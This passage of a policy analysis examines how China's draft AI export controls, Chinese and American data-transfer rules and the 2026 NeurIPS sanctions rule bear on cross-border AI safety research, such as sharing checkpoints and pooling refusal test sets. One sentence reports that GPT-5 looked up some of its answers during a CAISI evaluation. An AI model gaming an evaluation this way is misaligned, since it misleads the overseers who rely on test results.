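| Puts a "lightweight" version on users' own devices | Outside the controls, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
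| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export that should qualify for an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

An ordinary licence takes two steps. Before signing a contract, the exporter applies to the provincial commerce department, and science officials review the technology. If they agree, the exporter signs the contract and then applies for the licence. The ministry says that under an automatic licence, a company could essentially export as soon as it had reported what it was exporting. But the ministries have not yet set out the procedure or said who qualifies.

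The catalogue has included some AI technology since 2020, and experience since then suggests that enforcement may be looser than the wording. One existing item, on personalised recommendations, is broad enough to cover algorithms that many internet companies use, but according to the guide on Mondaq, companies have rarely applied for licences for restricted technology. Officials decide case by case, and the public cannot look up their decisions.

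### Registration before export

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register any of the 40 technologies with the commerce ministry before sending it abroad, including exports that were under way on 16 October. The requirement applies to transferring ownership abroad, licensing domestic technology for use abroad, bringing the technology's owner under foreign control, and any other situations the ministry adds. When registering, a company states who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what expected price (經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026)).

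A company registers by filing a form and does not have to wait for approval, but it has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. It is less clear whether publishing weights counts as an export. A cautious developer would register, because an open licence lets people abroad use domestic technology and the form has a space for exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks that space may refer to open releases and to code shared within a corporate group.

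### Four acts under the draft

**Publishing a very large model's weights.** Suppose Moonshot AI wants to publish the weights of a successor to Kimi K3 with three trillion parameters. The model would be restricted because of its size. National Law Review stresses that the exemption for public technology would not help, because a first release is not yet public. Moonshot AI would probably only have to register before the rule took effect, but would need an automatic licence afterwards. If it had trained the model on core data, it could not publish it at all. People could go on sharing Kimi K3, which is already public.

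A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI would find it harder to give an American evaluator an unreleased checkpoint than to publish the same model to the whole world. Key checkpoints are on the restricted list, and the ministries do not promise automatic licences for sharing one with a single foreign organisation. They do promise them for joint research with overseas resources, and the two sides might qualify by describing the test that way, but it is not yet known what the phrase covers. Otherwise, Moonshot AI would need an ordinary licence.

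This discourages staged releases. A Chinese developer that wanted to give foreign defenders the weights two weeks before publication might wait months for permission, while one that published immediately might need only to file a form. The developer could let the defenders use the model through its own service, which the draft does not control, but they could not retrain it to see what an attacker might do. Alternatively, a Chinese institute could test the checkpoint in China and publish the scores with a hash of the weights. Neither would reveal the model, so this seems compatible with the draft.

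If Alibaba moved a restricted model to its own data centre in Singapore, that would count as an export, even if customers there only sent prompts and received answers. Alibaba could probably get an automatic licence. It would be less likely to get one for an American company's cloud, because the ministry offers these licences for the developer's own cloud and similar cases where it considers the risk controllable. If the weights were already public, an American company could host them without permission from anyone in China.

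The draft controls would not restrict the publication of most safety papers, because the listed technologies do not include methods for training a model to refuse requests or for explaining its behaviour. A paper that revealed a new way to train models above the thresholds, or a very effective method of finding software flaws, might contain restricted technology. It would be exempt once published, but the ministry's list of cases for automatic licences mentions open-sourcing and not the first publication of a paper. Papers may still qualify, because the list is open-ended. A Chinese author who sent such a paper to an American co-author before publication would have the same difficulty, unless officials accepted it as joint research.

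The draft controls could prohibit outright sharing a detailed account of an AI system that writes and disguises malware, if the system met the thresholds. Researchers could still report how often a model succeeded at such tasks, which is most of the information needed to compare risks. Sharing the test questions may also raise problems under the separate law on data transfers.

### From draft to final rule

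It is unclear whether the ministries have issued a final version since the comment period closed on 15 November. Articles by Jincheng Tongda & Neal on 17 November and Akin on 20 November still described a draft, but they are weak evidence that no final version had been issued, because the first relied on documents from October and the second wrote as if the deadline had not passed.

Earlier revisions took much longer than a few weeks. The ministries were consulting on battery technology controls in January 2025 and adopted them that July. For the previous revision, they published a draft in late 2022 and the final catalogue in December 2023. At a similar pace, they would adopt the AI rule between the spring and autumn of 2027.

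The ministries may also change the draft. The law firm Han Kun found that they narrowed or clarified some entries on new technologies in the 2022 draft after hearing from industry. Developers have good reason to ask for a named ranking, a definition of "lightweight", and a firm commitment that automatic licences will be granted automatically. They also have a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect, so a burst of releases before then would not mean that Beijing had decided to encourage them.

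### Why Beijing might want the controls

The commerce ministry presents the draft as a safety measure. It warns that AI-written malware could harm national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained the technology, and says that AI must stay under human control. The proposed ban on exporting such malware technology fits this explanation better than the rules for large models do. Two of the three thresholds for large models measure the resources that went into a model, and the third could measure almost anything. None requires testing whether the model is dangerous. The ministries also promise the most lenient treatment to open releases, even though developers cannot recall them.

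If safety is the main purpose, officials will probably add conditions to the automatic licence, such as tests for hacking ability or a delay to give defenders time to prepare. They would hold up a small model that is good at attacking networks and let a larger, harmless one through.

Others see the draft as a bargaining tool. 世界新聞網's *反制美封鎖晶片 中收緊AI大模型出口 關鍵技術納管* presents it as retaliation for American restrictions on chips. China added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing. The ministry denies targeting any country.

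Open weights are awkward to use in bargaining, though, because China cannot publish a model for Indian and Brazilian users while keeping it from Americans. It would have to stop the release altogether and give up influence everywhere. Officials could restrict private licences and company sales more selectively. If the controls are a bargaining tool, approvals would become faster or slower as relations with Washington changed, regardless of the model's capabilities.

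The controls may also protect commercial assets. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore, but the Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review. The new rules would give it another way to stop such sales. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management in step with*, a commentary in Global Times, complains that American investment rules have led some funds to require the Chinese companies they invest in to move abroad, and mentions an AI video company that took its whole team and technology to the United States.

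Automatic licences for open releases can be consistent with this reading. A company that publishes its weights gives away a valuable asset, but it can keep its training code, data and methods secret, and the draft also covers much of that. If protecting assets is the main aim, Chinese companies will go on publishing weights but reveal less about how they made them, and officials will be strictest about acquisitions and relocations. Officials might later decide that the weights of the best models are too valuable to give away, and more of these models would then be available only as a service.

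There is direct evidence that the ministries also want information. The commerce ministry says one purpose of registration is to learn which technologies companies want to export. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with this kind of interim registration, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. If so, releases would show few changes for now, and the final list would differ from the draft where registrations show that a threshold covers too much or too little. This explanation is compatible with all the others, because officials need the same information whether they want to prevent cyberattacks or keep companies in China.

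Beijing's handling of Alibaba's planned models could help show which explanation is right. Each model would have at least five trillion parameters, so Alibaba would need a licence to publish it once the rule took effect. A quick licence without conditions would suggest that Beijing still values open releases more than control over the weights. If officials asked for hacking tests first, that would support the safety explanation, while a delay that ended after a concession on chips would suggest bargaining.

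## Data law applied to a shared safety test set

China's draft export controls concern AI models and the methods behind them. Researchers who want to exchange test data also have to follow data laws, which are already in force in both countries. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that a university in Beijing and one in California want to pool material for testing whether models refuse harmful requests. They are considering three versions of the project:

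- 5,000 prompts that the researchers invented, with no personal data;
- chat records from 200,000 real users;
- records of failures by models that helped to run critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

Suppose too that neither university is under sanctions, which would raise separate problems.

### The Chinese rules

China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law both date from 2021. Under the Data Security Law, authorities classify data by the harm a leak could do, and data counts as "important" if a leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Personal Information Protection Law protects information about identifiable people, with extra protection for sensitive information such as medical records, bank accounts and a person's movements. Information stops being personal only if nobody can trace it back to a person.

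The procedure for sending data abroad depends mostly on how many people the data concerns. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), a sender adds up everyone whose information it has sent abroad since 1 January:

| What the sender exports | Procedure |
|---|---|
| No personal information or important data | None |
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
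| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract or a certification |
| Ordinary personal information on at least 1 million people, or sensitive information on at least 10,000 | A security assessment |
| Any important data | A security assessment |

The rules are stricter for operators of critical infrastructure, which generally need an assessment to export any personal information at all.

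For a standard contract, the sender and the foreign recipient sign terms the regulator wrote, and the sender files the contract. According to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*, certification suits repeated transfers because it lasts three years and the sender does not have to file each transfer. The security assessment is the most demanding procedure. Under the regulator's 2022 measures, the sender must examine the risks itself before applying, considering whether the transfer is necessary, how sensitive the data is, and whether the recipient can protect it.

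Under the 2024 provisions, data from academic cooperation is exempt from all three procedures only if it contains no personal information or important data. The exemption therefore does not cover real users' chats.

Even when no procedure applies, a sender of personal information normally has to notify the people concerned, get their consent and assess the effects on them. Someone who asked a chatbot for help with a crime is unlikely to consent to researchers sending the conversation to California, so a safety test set built from the records users release may lack the requests researchers most want to study.

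Simplified rules for small organisations, meaning those that handle data on fewer than 100,000 people, took effect on 1 September 2026. Mondaq's *China Cross-border Data Transfer* (2026) explains that some of these organisations no longer have to go through an export procedure, although the basic protections for sensitive information remain.

Enforcement has also become stricter. The authorities fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan for illegally exporting personal data, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). In 2025 they penalised the Shanghai branch of Dior for sending customer data to Paris without a valid procedure, proper notice, separate consent or encryption. In July 2026 the regulator explained that a company may send a job applicant's résumé to a foreign office only if that office has a role in hiring, and may include only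 the details that office needs. By the same reasoning, the Beijing university should remove from the chats everything that the safety test does not require.

### How a researcher learns that data is important

The 2024 provisions require senders to identify and declare important data, but do not require an assessment for important data unless the relevant authority has told the sender, or publicly announced, that the data is important. A researcher who has received no such notice and does not find the data in the published lists can therefore send it without an assessment for important data.

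This protection is uncertain because the duty to identify important data remains, and the provisions do not specify what happens if a researcher fails to recognise data they should have. The academic exemption is similarly unclear, because it excludes important data without repeating the notification condition. A power company may also have received a notice about its records that the university never saw, so the university should at least ask the company and preferably keep a record of the answer.

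Free-trade zones can publish lists of the data that needs an export procedure, and organisations in the zone may export any other data without one. Beijing's city authorities draw up their list one industry at a time, so a researcher may find detailed rules for cars but none for the industry they need.

The car section of the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) counts undisclosed major vulnerabilities and data from security tests of critical infrastructure as important data. It also counts data that someone could combine and analyse to work out sensitive locations. Records that are harmless separately might therefore become important data once the universities combine them in a shared test set.

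China's guidelines for car data took effect in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *China's 2026 Automotive Data Cross-Border Transfer Guidelines*, they exempt some research and standards work, as well as vulnerability data that the sender has reported to the industry ministry. Power grid researchers cannot assume the same exemptions apply to them.

It is also unclear when a large collection of personal information becomes important data. Liu Jinrui, a researcher at the China Law Society, argued in a 2024 law journal article that the exemptions for personal information remove only procedures meant to protect individuals. If he is right, an exempt transfer might still need an assessment on national security grounds.

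Keeping important data is a burden even if the data never leaves China. Since August 2026, holders have had to assess the security risks at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026). They submit a report of the assessment to a regulator, which shares it with the police and state security authorities. A university might reasonably decide not to hold the records at all.

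### The American rule

The main American restriction took effect on 8 April 2025. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The restrictions also apply to "covered persons", which include organisations based in those countries, organisations at least half owned by them or by those countries' governments, and foreigners who work for any of these or live mainly in those countries. The Beijing university is a covered person, but a Chinese student in California is not, because the rule treats people in the United States as Americans unless the government has individually designated them.

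The rule applies to sensitive data about Americans once the amount passes a threshold, which depends on the type of data:

| Type of data | Threshold: more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
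| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

To check whether it has reached a threshold, an organisation counts everything it has shared with the same foreign partner over the previous 12 months. If a dataset contains several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The rule covers some government-related data in any amount. The definitions were still in the federal code on 15 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

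Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program* warns researchers that the rule applies even if the data is anonymised or encrypted. It also applies if the people concerned give permission, because the Justice Department thinks individuals cannot judge the risk to national security. A researcher in Beijing who analyses the records remotely but cannot download them still counts as having access under the rule.

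But the rule applies only to certain commercial dealings. An American may not sell or license bulk sensitive data to a covered person. An American who hires a covered person, buys services from one or accepts investment from one must meet federal security requirements if the deal gives access to the data. All of these dealings involve payment or something else of value. The department explained that a shared interest in research, or the possibility of writing a paper together, would generally not count as payment, so much ordinary academic sharing falls outside the rule.

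The department refused a blanket exemption for research without federal funding, but it exempted work under a federal grant or contract, even if other funders contribute. As an example of exempt work, the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, describes a hospital with a federal grant that gives a foreign laboratory access to bulk human genomic data. The rule also does not cover data that is lawfully available to everyone, such as data in an open research archive. Researchers with a doubtful case can ask the department for an opinion or apply for a licence.

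The rule is hard to avoid by working through a partner in a third country. An American who sells the data to a company in Singapore, for example, must make the buyer promise not to resell it to China.

### The three versions

| Material | From Beijing to California | From California to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 invented prompts | Free to move | Free to move |
| Chat records from 200,000 users | Movable after a contract or certification, or after an assessment if at least 10,000 users reveal sensitive information | Generally free if nobody pays; barred if Beijing buys bulk sensitive data |
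| Infrastructure failures | Movable only after an assessment if the records are important data; otherwise free if they contain no personal information | Outside the rule on sensitive data if they contain no personal or government-related data |

The version with invented prompts qualifies for China's academic exemption, and the American rule does not cover it. But a prompt that asks for a false accusation against a real person still contains personal information, and one that describes an unpublished flaw in a real power station may contain important data. The researchers can avoid both problems by using fictional people and places. Reference answers with working malware could also raise problems under China's draft export controls, so the universities should share only the prompts.

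The Beijing university could share the chat records under a standard contract or certification if the Chinese users had revealed nothing sensitive, because 200,000 people is between the two thresholds for ordinary information. But it would need an assessment if just 5% of them had revealed something sensitive, which seems likely because people ask chatbots about illnesses and debts. Thorough anonymisation could take the records outside the law on personal information, but software can easily miss the employers, relatives and home towns that users mention in the middle of sentences.

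The same share also matters when data goes from California to Beijing. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Data Security Program* notes that the American definition of health data includes symptoms, exercise logs and medicines. If more than 5% of the 200,000 American users had mentioned such things, the collection would probably pass the threshold for health data. The California university could then generally give the records to the Beijing university for free, but could not sell them. If it paid the Beijing university to label them, it would have to meet the security requirements, which are meant to keep covered persons from seeing identifiable data, so the Chinese labellers might be unable to read the chats in full.

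Pooling records makes it harder to tell whether either university has been paid. If each gives its records on condition that it receives the other's, each gets something of value. The department's explanation that shared interest in research is not payment may not cover such a swap. The universities could make each contribution unconditional, but asking for an opinion first would be safer.

The researchers could also use fewer records. With 9,000 users in each country, the American collection would be under the thresholds for health, finances and identifiers if they removed any genetic data, biometric identifiers and precise locations. Sensitive information would probably still require the Beijing university to have a contract or certification, but not an assessment.

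A sample of 9,000 chats is large enough to measure common failures. If a model gave harmful answers in 4% of chats, the researchers could estimate the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 chats would appear about 20 times among 200,000 chats and would have roughly a 40% chance of not appearing among 9,000. The universities could not build a larger sample by sending many small batches in the same year, because both countries add the batches together.

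The infrastructure records are harder for the Chinese side to share. A record of how a model mishandled a power failure may show how the grid works and where it is weak, so officials could well consider it important data. The Chinese university would then need an assessment, and could not send the record if officials refused. The Justice Department's rule would not stop the California university from sending similar records that contain no personal or government-related data, although the grid operator might forbid it by contract.

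### Testing without moving the data

The universities could keep their records in their own countries and exchange only software and results. They would write one program that gives each chat to a model and grades the answer. Each university would run it on its own records and report how often the model failed. If both used AISI's Inspect, they would already have a common way to run the test. The totals would contain no personal information if the researchers left out very small groups in which someone might recognise an individual.

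The main loss is that neither side can check the other's results for mistakes. Suppose both universities test the same model on 10,000 chats, and the one in Beijing reports 300 failures while the one in California reports 500. The model may be less safe in English, American users may ask more dangerous questions, or the grading software may miss harmful answers in Chinese. Each university can look for errors in its own records, but it has to trust the other to do the same. CAISI could not have learned from totals alone that GPT-5 had looked up some of its answers.

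The 5,000 invented prompts could solve part of this problem. Both universities could run them in both languages and exchange every answer and grade, which would expose faults in the software and disagreements about what counts as harmful. But real conversations are longer and messier, so a grader that does well on the prompts may still do badly on them.

When a real chat produces a surprising failure, a researcher could write a similar chat with none of the original details and send that to the partner instead. The researcher should first check that the model also fails on the new chat, because the rewriting may have removed whatever caused the failure.

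A visit might allow a more direct check. A Beijing researcher who travelled to California would generally not be a covered person while there, so the rule would not stop them from reading American records on the university's computers. It is less clear whether an American could do the same in Beijing. China's guidelines on car data treat access by foreign organisations or personnel to data stored in China as an export, and this might include access by a visitor from a Californian university.

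More elaborate techniques let partners calculate a joint result from encrypted data, or train a model at each site and exchange only the changes to its parameters. These reduce what each side sees, but the American rule may still cover them. One of the rule's examples, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, is a chatbot that was trained on Americans' sensitive data and can disclose it to users. The universities would have to check that their jointly trained model could not disclose such data.

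Exchanging totals is also less safe for infrastructure. Beijing's list of important data includes some statistics on electric-car charging, so a table of failures by power station could be as sensitive as the records behind it. The researchers could reproduce the failures in a simulated grid, which would make this version much more like the invented prompts. The American side could then repeat every test, but could not confirm that the simulation matched the real failures.

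### Effects on real projects

It is unclear whether these rules have already changed or stopped any joint safety project. The Ctrip and Dior cases concerned customer data. Several commenters on the American rule feared, before it took effect, that it would obstruct international research, but the Justice Department replied that they had not given enough information to show whether it would apply to their work. Researchers who drop a project during planning also have little reason to announce the decision.

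Universities take the American rule seriously. For example, the University of California Office of the President's *Compliance Alert 33* includes contract language that its campuses can use. A researcher there would probably have to consult the university's compliance staff about exchanging chat records, even if no payment is involved. The invented prompts should need little more than a check that they are invented.

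## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026

Sanctions can obstruct joint research even when the partners exchange no restricted data. In 2025, 141 papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS had authors in both China and the United States. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it could not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions. The rule as worded appeared to exclude some of China's largest technology companies. NeurIPS withdrew most of it within four days, but by then two Chinese scientific bodies had turned against the conference.

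### From the handbook to the apology

On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit registered in California, published its handbook for the December conference. The foundation wrote that American law prohibited it from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people who represented sanctioned institutions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reproduces the new rule, which *The Wire China* and other outlets reported on. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, noted that NeurIPS had previously excluded only organisations on the SDN List, the Treasury's list of parties Americans may not deal with.

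The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. The tool searches several lists at once, including the SDN List and a list of companies that the United States links to China's military-industrial complex. The second list includes Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, but it only stops Americans from trading the companies' publicly listed securities. An author who searched for Huawei would have found a match and could easily have concluded that NeurIPS would reject the company's papers.

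The Wire China named Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk among the companies affected, and reported that the rule also appeared to bar their collaborators. One author at Huawei could therefore have kept a paper by several universities out of the conference. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* also named Tencent, whose inclusion is harder to explain because it is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which OFAC's tool does not search.

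The effect on universities was less clear. Several Chinese universities, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology, are on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The Commerce Department maintains that list, so OFAC's tool does not search it either. But the handbook also mentioned "trade restrictions", so a researcher at the Harbin institute could reasonably have feared exclusion.

Press coverage added to the confusion. The AI-generated notes beside Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly described Huawei and SMIC as being on the SDN List. Yicai Global (2026) wrote that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the "entity list".

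On Wednesday 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national scientific body, followed on Thursday. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that CAST accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. NeurIPS posted a vague first response on Thursday, without an explicit apology.

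On Friday CAST stopped funding travel to the conference. NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards and narrowed the rule. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and denied ever intending to restrict participation more than the law required.

The boycott probably made NeurIPS act faster. The conference relied on 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025), many of whom work or trained in China. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out that a conference can respond to fewer submissions by changing its acceptance rate, but a shortage of reviewers directly lowers review quality. Still, researchers outside China had also objected, and the foundation had a legal mistake to correct regardless of the boycott.

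### The revised rule

NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* still excludes anyone on the SDN List and any person or institution that NeurIPS "reasonably believes" represents or is affiliated with a listed party. It explicitly allows submissions from "Non-SDN" institutions, so researchers at Huawei, which is not on the list, can submit papers.

NeurIPS does not explain what counts as affiliation. A full-time employee of a listed organisation is clearly affiliated, but it is unclear whether a part-time adviser or a student with a grant from the organisation is. The revised text also places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury. By 13 April the eligibility section of the NeurIPS handbook (2026) consisted of one link, mislabelled as State Department guidelines.

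### Lost funding and refused reviews

Despite the apology, CAST still had its measures in place when The Wire China reported on the dispute in April. They are narrower than some accounts suggest. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) stops counting NeurIPS papers as representative achievements in applications for CAST-funded projects. The association still recognises a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society has evaluated it fairly. It did not tell universities to ignore the papers in staff promotions, though some may follow its example.

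Some researchers refused to work for the conference. Caixin Global named two at Tencent who declined senior roles and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who declined to review for the first time since 2020. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes a similar refusal by Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore. She had no connection to a listed institution but objected to the policy on principle. She welcomed the correction the next day but still disliked unilateral American control over academic publishing.

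Other researchers in China kept working for the conference, and months after the dispute its list of organisers still included people from Peking University and Ant Group. One organiser, Lijun Wu, wrote on Chinese social media that researchers could not always tie their destiny to rules made by others. Meanwhile, CAST and other national bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those events more competitive.

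It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese participation, because the conference does not open in Sydney until 6 December. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* provides a baseline, attributing 12,046 author entries to China and 9,058 to the United States. Tsinghua University had 859, more than any other institution, and Google had 550. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* estimates that mainland Chinese institutions account for 12–15% of accepted papers, which is hard to reconcile with these totals.

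If the Chinese total falls in 2026, the boycott will be only one possible reason. A similar fall in Chinese participation at comparable conferences that had no such dispute would suggest other causes. Attendance is a separate measure, since a researcher can have a paper accepted and still lack the money to travel to Sydney.

### What the lists forbid

The SDN List is the most severe of the lists in the dispute. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party, and they need permission for almost any dealing with that party. Under the Entity List, anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export rules generally needs a licence. "Technology" includes technical information, so emailing it can be an export.

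| | SDN List | Entity List | Chinese military-industrial list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible department | Treasury | Commerce | Treasury |
| Main restriction | Almost all dealings, including services | Exports of goods, software and technology | Trade in publicly listed securities |
| Reviewing or publishing a listed party's paper | Legally unsettled | Generally allowed | Allowed |
| Writing a paper with a listed party | Risky, because the help may count as a service | Generally allowed if the authors intend to publish everything they share | Allowed |
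| Sending a listed party unpublished code | Probably prohibited | Needs a licence unless an exclusion applies | Allowed |

An organisation on more than one list is subject to the strictest applicable rule. Huawei is on both the Entity List and the military-industrial list, so NeurIPS can publish its papers, but an American company may need a licence to send it software.

NeurIPS treats reviewing a paper by someone on the SDN List as a prohibited service. That may be right, but *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that no court has decided the question. The law that authorises most sanctions exempts information and informational materials. This exemption clearly covers importing a finished book, but it is less clear whether it protects reviewers, who suggest changes to an unfinished paper.

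Earlier OFAC decisions give only partial answers. OFAC once required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under trade embargoes. It reversed this in 2004, and according to The Transmitter the decision let one publisher's journals go on reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Caixin Global reports that substantial rewriting or co-authorship could still have counted as a prohibited service. NeurIPS's rule, however, concerns individually listed parties rather than the embargoed countries covered by that decision.

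In a lawsuit settled in 2024, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference is not necessarily a prohibited service. It attached several conditions, including that nobody paid the speakers or gave them technical assistance. Reviewers give authors detailed advice, so the settlement does not clearly cover peer review. WIRED's statement that there are no American rules on academic publishing or conference participation is therefore too strong, as is NeurIPS's statement that the law strictly prohibits reviewing.

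### Huawei and the IEEE

The publisher in the 2004 dispute was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional association. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE responded by stopping Huawei's employees from reviewing or editing papers before acceptance, although they could still submit their own work and attend conferences.

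The IEEE feared that sending a manuscript to a reviewer at Huawei could be an illegal export, because it would give the company unpublished technical material. Receiving a paper from Huawei did not create the same problem. NeurIPS's original rule was broader in that it would have excluded a company's papers as well as its reviewers.

The China Computer Federation reacted to the IEEE much as it later did to NeurIPS. The IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, less than three weeks after Huawei's listing, once the Commerce Department had clarified that its export rules did not prevent Huawei's employees from taking part in peer review.

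*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* considers the 2019 solution more secure than the 2026 one. The Commerce Department resolved the IEEE's doubts itself, whereas NeurIPS only changed its own interpretation and OFAC has issued no similar clarification. If the NeurIPS foundation's lawyers became more cautious, they could broaden the rule again without any change in the law.

### Publication and unpublished code

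American export rules do not cover most information and software published without restrictions on further distribution. Exceptions include certain encryption software. A Chinese researcher on the Entity List can read an American safety paper or download its public code like anyone else.

The exclusion also covers an unpublished manuscript or dataset that an author sends to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, if the author intends to make it public once it is accepted. A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

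These conditions create a difficulty for safety research that is too dangerous to publish. Suppose an American university and a Chinese company on the Entity List want to write a test of whether models can hack into a power station. If they intend to publish the questions, the American researchers can probably send drafts without a licence. But the questions may have to stay secret, and if the partners agree to that, the researchers may need a licence to send the same drafts.

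Code raises a similar problem. An American researcher may share a draft of the program that runs the test if the team plans to release it with the paper. A private tool that breaks a model's safeguards would be harder to share, especially if the team had decided it was too dangerous to publish. Researchers can reduce the problem with software such as AISI's Inspect, which keeps the secret questions separate from the code.

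The exclusion does not change the SDN List. Helping a listed person write a paper could still be a prohibited service, even if the paper is public and free for anyone to read.

### Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Two Chinese organisations that matter to safety research are on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added Z.ai in January 2025, saying its research helped to modernise China's military. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute that helped to host the 2024 meeting at which scientists wrote the Beijing statement on red lines. Both organisations objected to their listings.

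While these organisations remain on the list, Americans need a licence to send them anything covered by the export rules, including ordinary software that they could send to most other Chinese companies without one. The department's default is to refuse these licences. An American laboratory would therefore need a licence to lend BAAI advanced chips for a safety project, and the project's scientific value might not persuade officials to grant one.

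Much joint work remains possible because the restrictions concern exports to the listed organisation. CAISI could download and test GLM-5.2 because neither step required sending anything to Z.ai. It could also publish the results, which Z.ai's engineers could read. If it wanted to send Z.ai a private description of a serious flaw, its lawyers would first have to check whether the description counted as technology under the export rules.

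American scientists may also attend a meeting with BAAI and sign a public statement there. They would need to take more care in informal conversation, because describing an unpublished technique to a colleague can be an export even if nobody hands over a document. A listing does not normally extend to everyone who works with the organisation. Writing a paper with Z.ai does not put a Tsinghua professor on the Entity List, although the professor is not allowed to pass controlled technology on to the company.

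### Funding and proposed bans

An American researcher can lose public funding over a project that complies with sanctions and export rules. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people who take part in "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes from receiving federal research grants. The Defense Department also considers applicants' ties to listed foreign institutions when it decides whether a project is too risky to fund. Neither rule prohibits all work with Chinese universities.

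Some members of Congress want to go much further. The SAFE Research Act, proposed by Representative John Moolenaar in 2025, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with people affiliated with hostile foreign entities. Its definition of such work covered joint papers. The House passed it that September as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final act in December. Its supporters can try again in later defence bills.

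In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit Americans from working on AI research and development with Chinese institutions. It had not become law by the end of that year, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Such a ban would affect safety research much more than the revised NeurIPS rule does, because it would apply to ordinary universities that are not on any list.

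Supporters of such restrictions are mainly concerned about China's military. In September 2025 the House committee on competition with China, which Moolenaar chairs, counted about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that involved Chinese partners and had US Defense Department support. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. Supporters argue that taxpayers should not pay for work that could strengthen an adversary's weapons, and that Chinese law and political pressure make it hard for a civilian university to refuse to help the military.

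The committee's count shows that such partnerships are common, but not how much they helped the Chinese military. Many of the results were public anyway. Opponents of the SAFE Research Act also objected that researchers could lose funding over papers that were legal when they wrote them. They warned that Americans would lose contact with leading scientists in subjects where China is strong. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that both countries gain from each other's work, and cited the influence of DeepSeek and Qwen on methods used throughout the industry.

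Restrictions on particular projects would address the military concern with less damage to safety research. A jointly written test of whether chatbots give false medical advice has little military value, while unpublished research on finding software flaws could have a lot. A funding rule based only on the partner's nationality or employer treats both projects the same way.

### Why institutions forbid more than the law does

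NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, most with several authors. Its staff could not analyse the legal position of every author's employer, so a searchable government database must have looked like a convenient basis for a rule. But a match shows only that an organisation is on some list, and someone still has to check what restrictions apply to organisations on that list.

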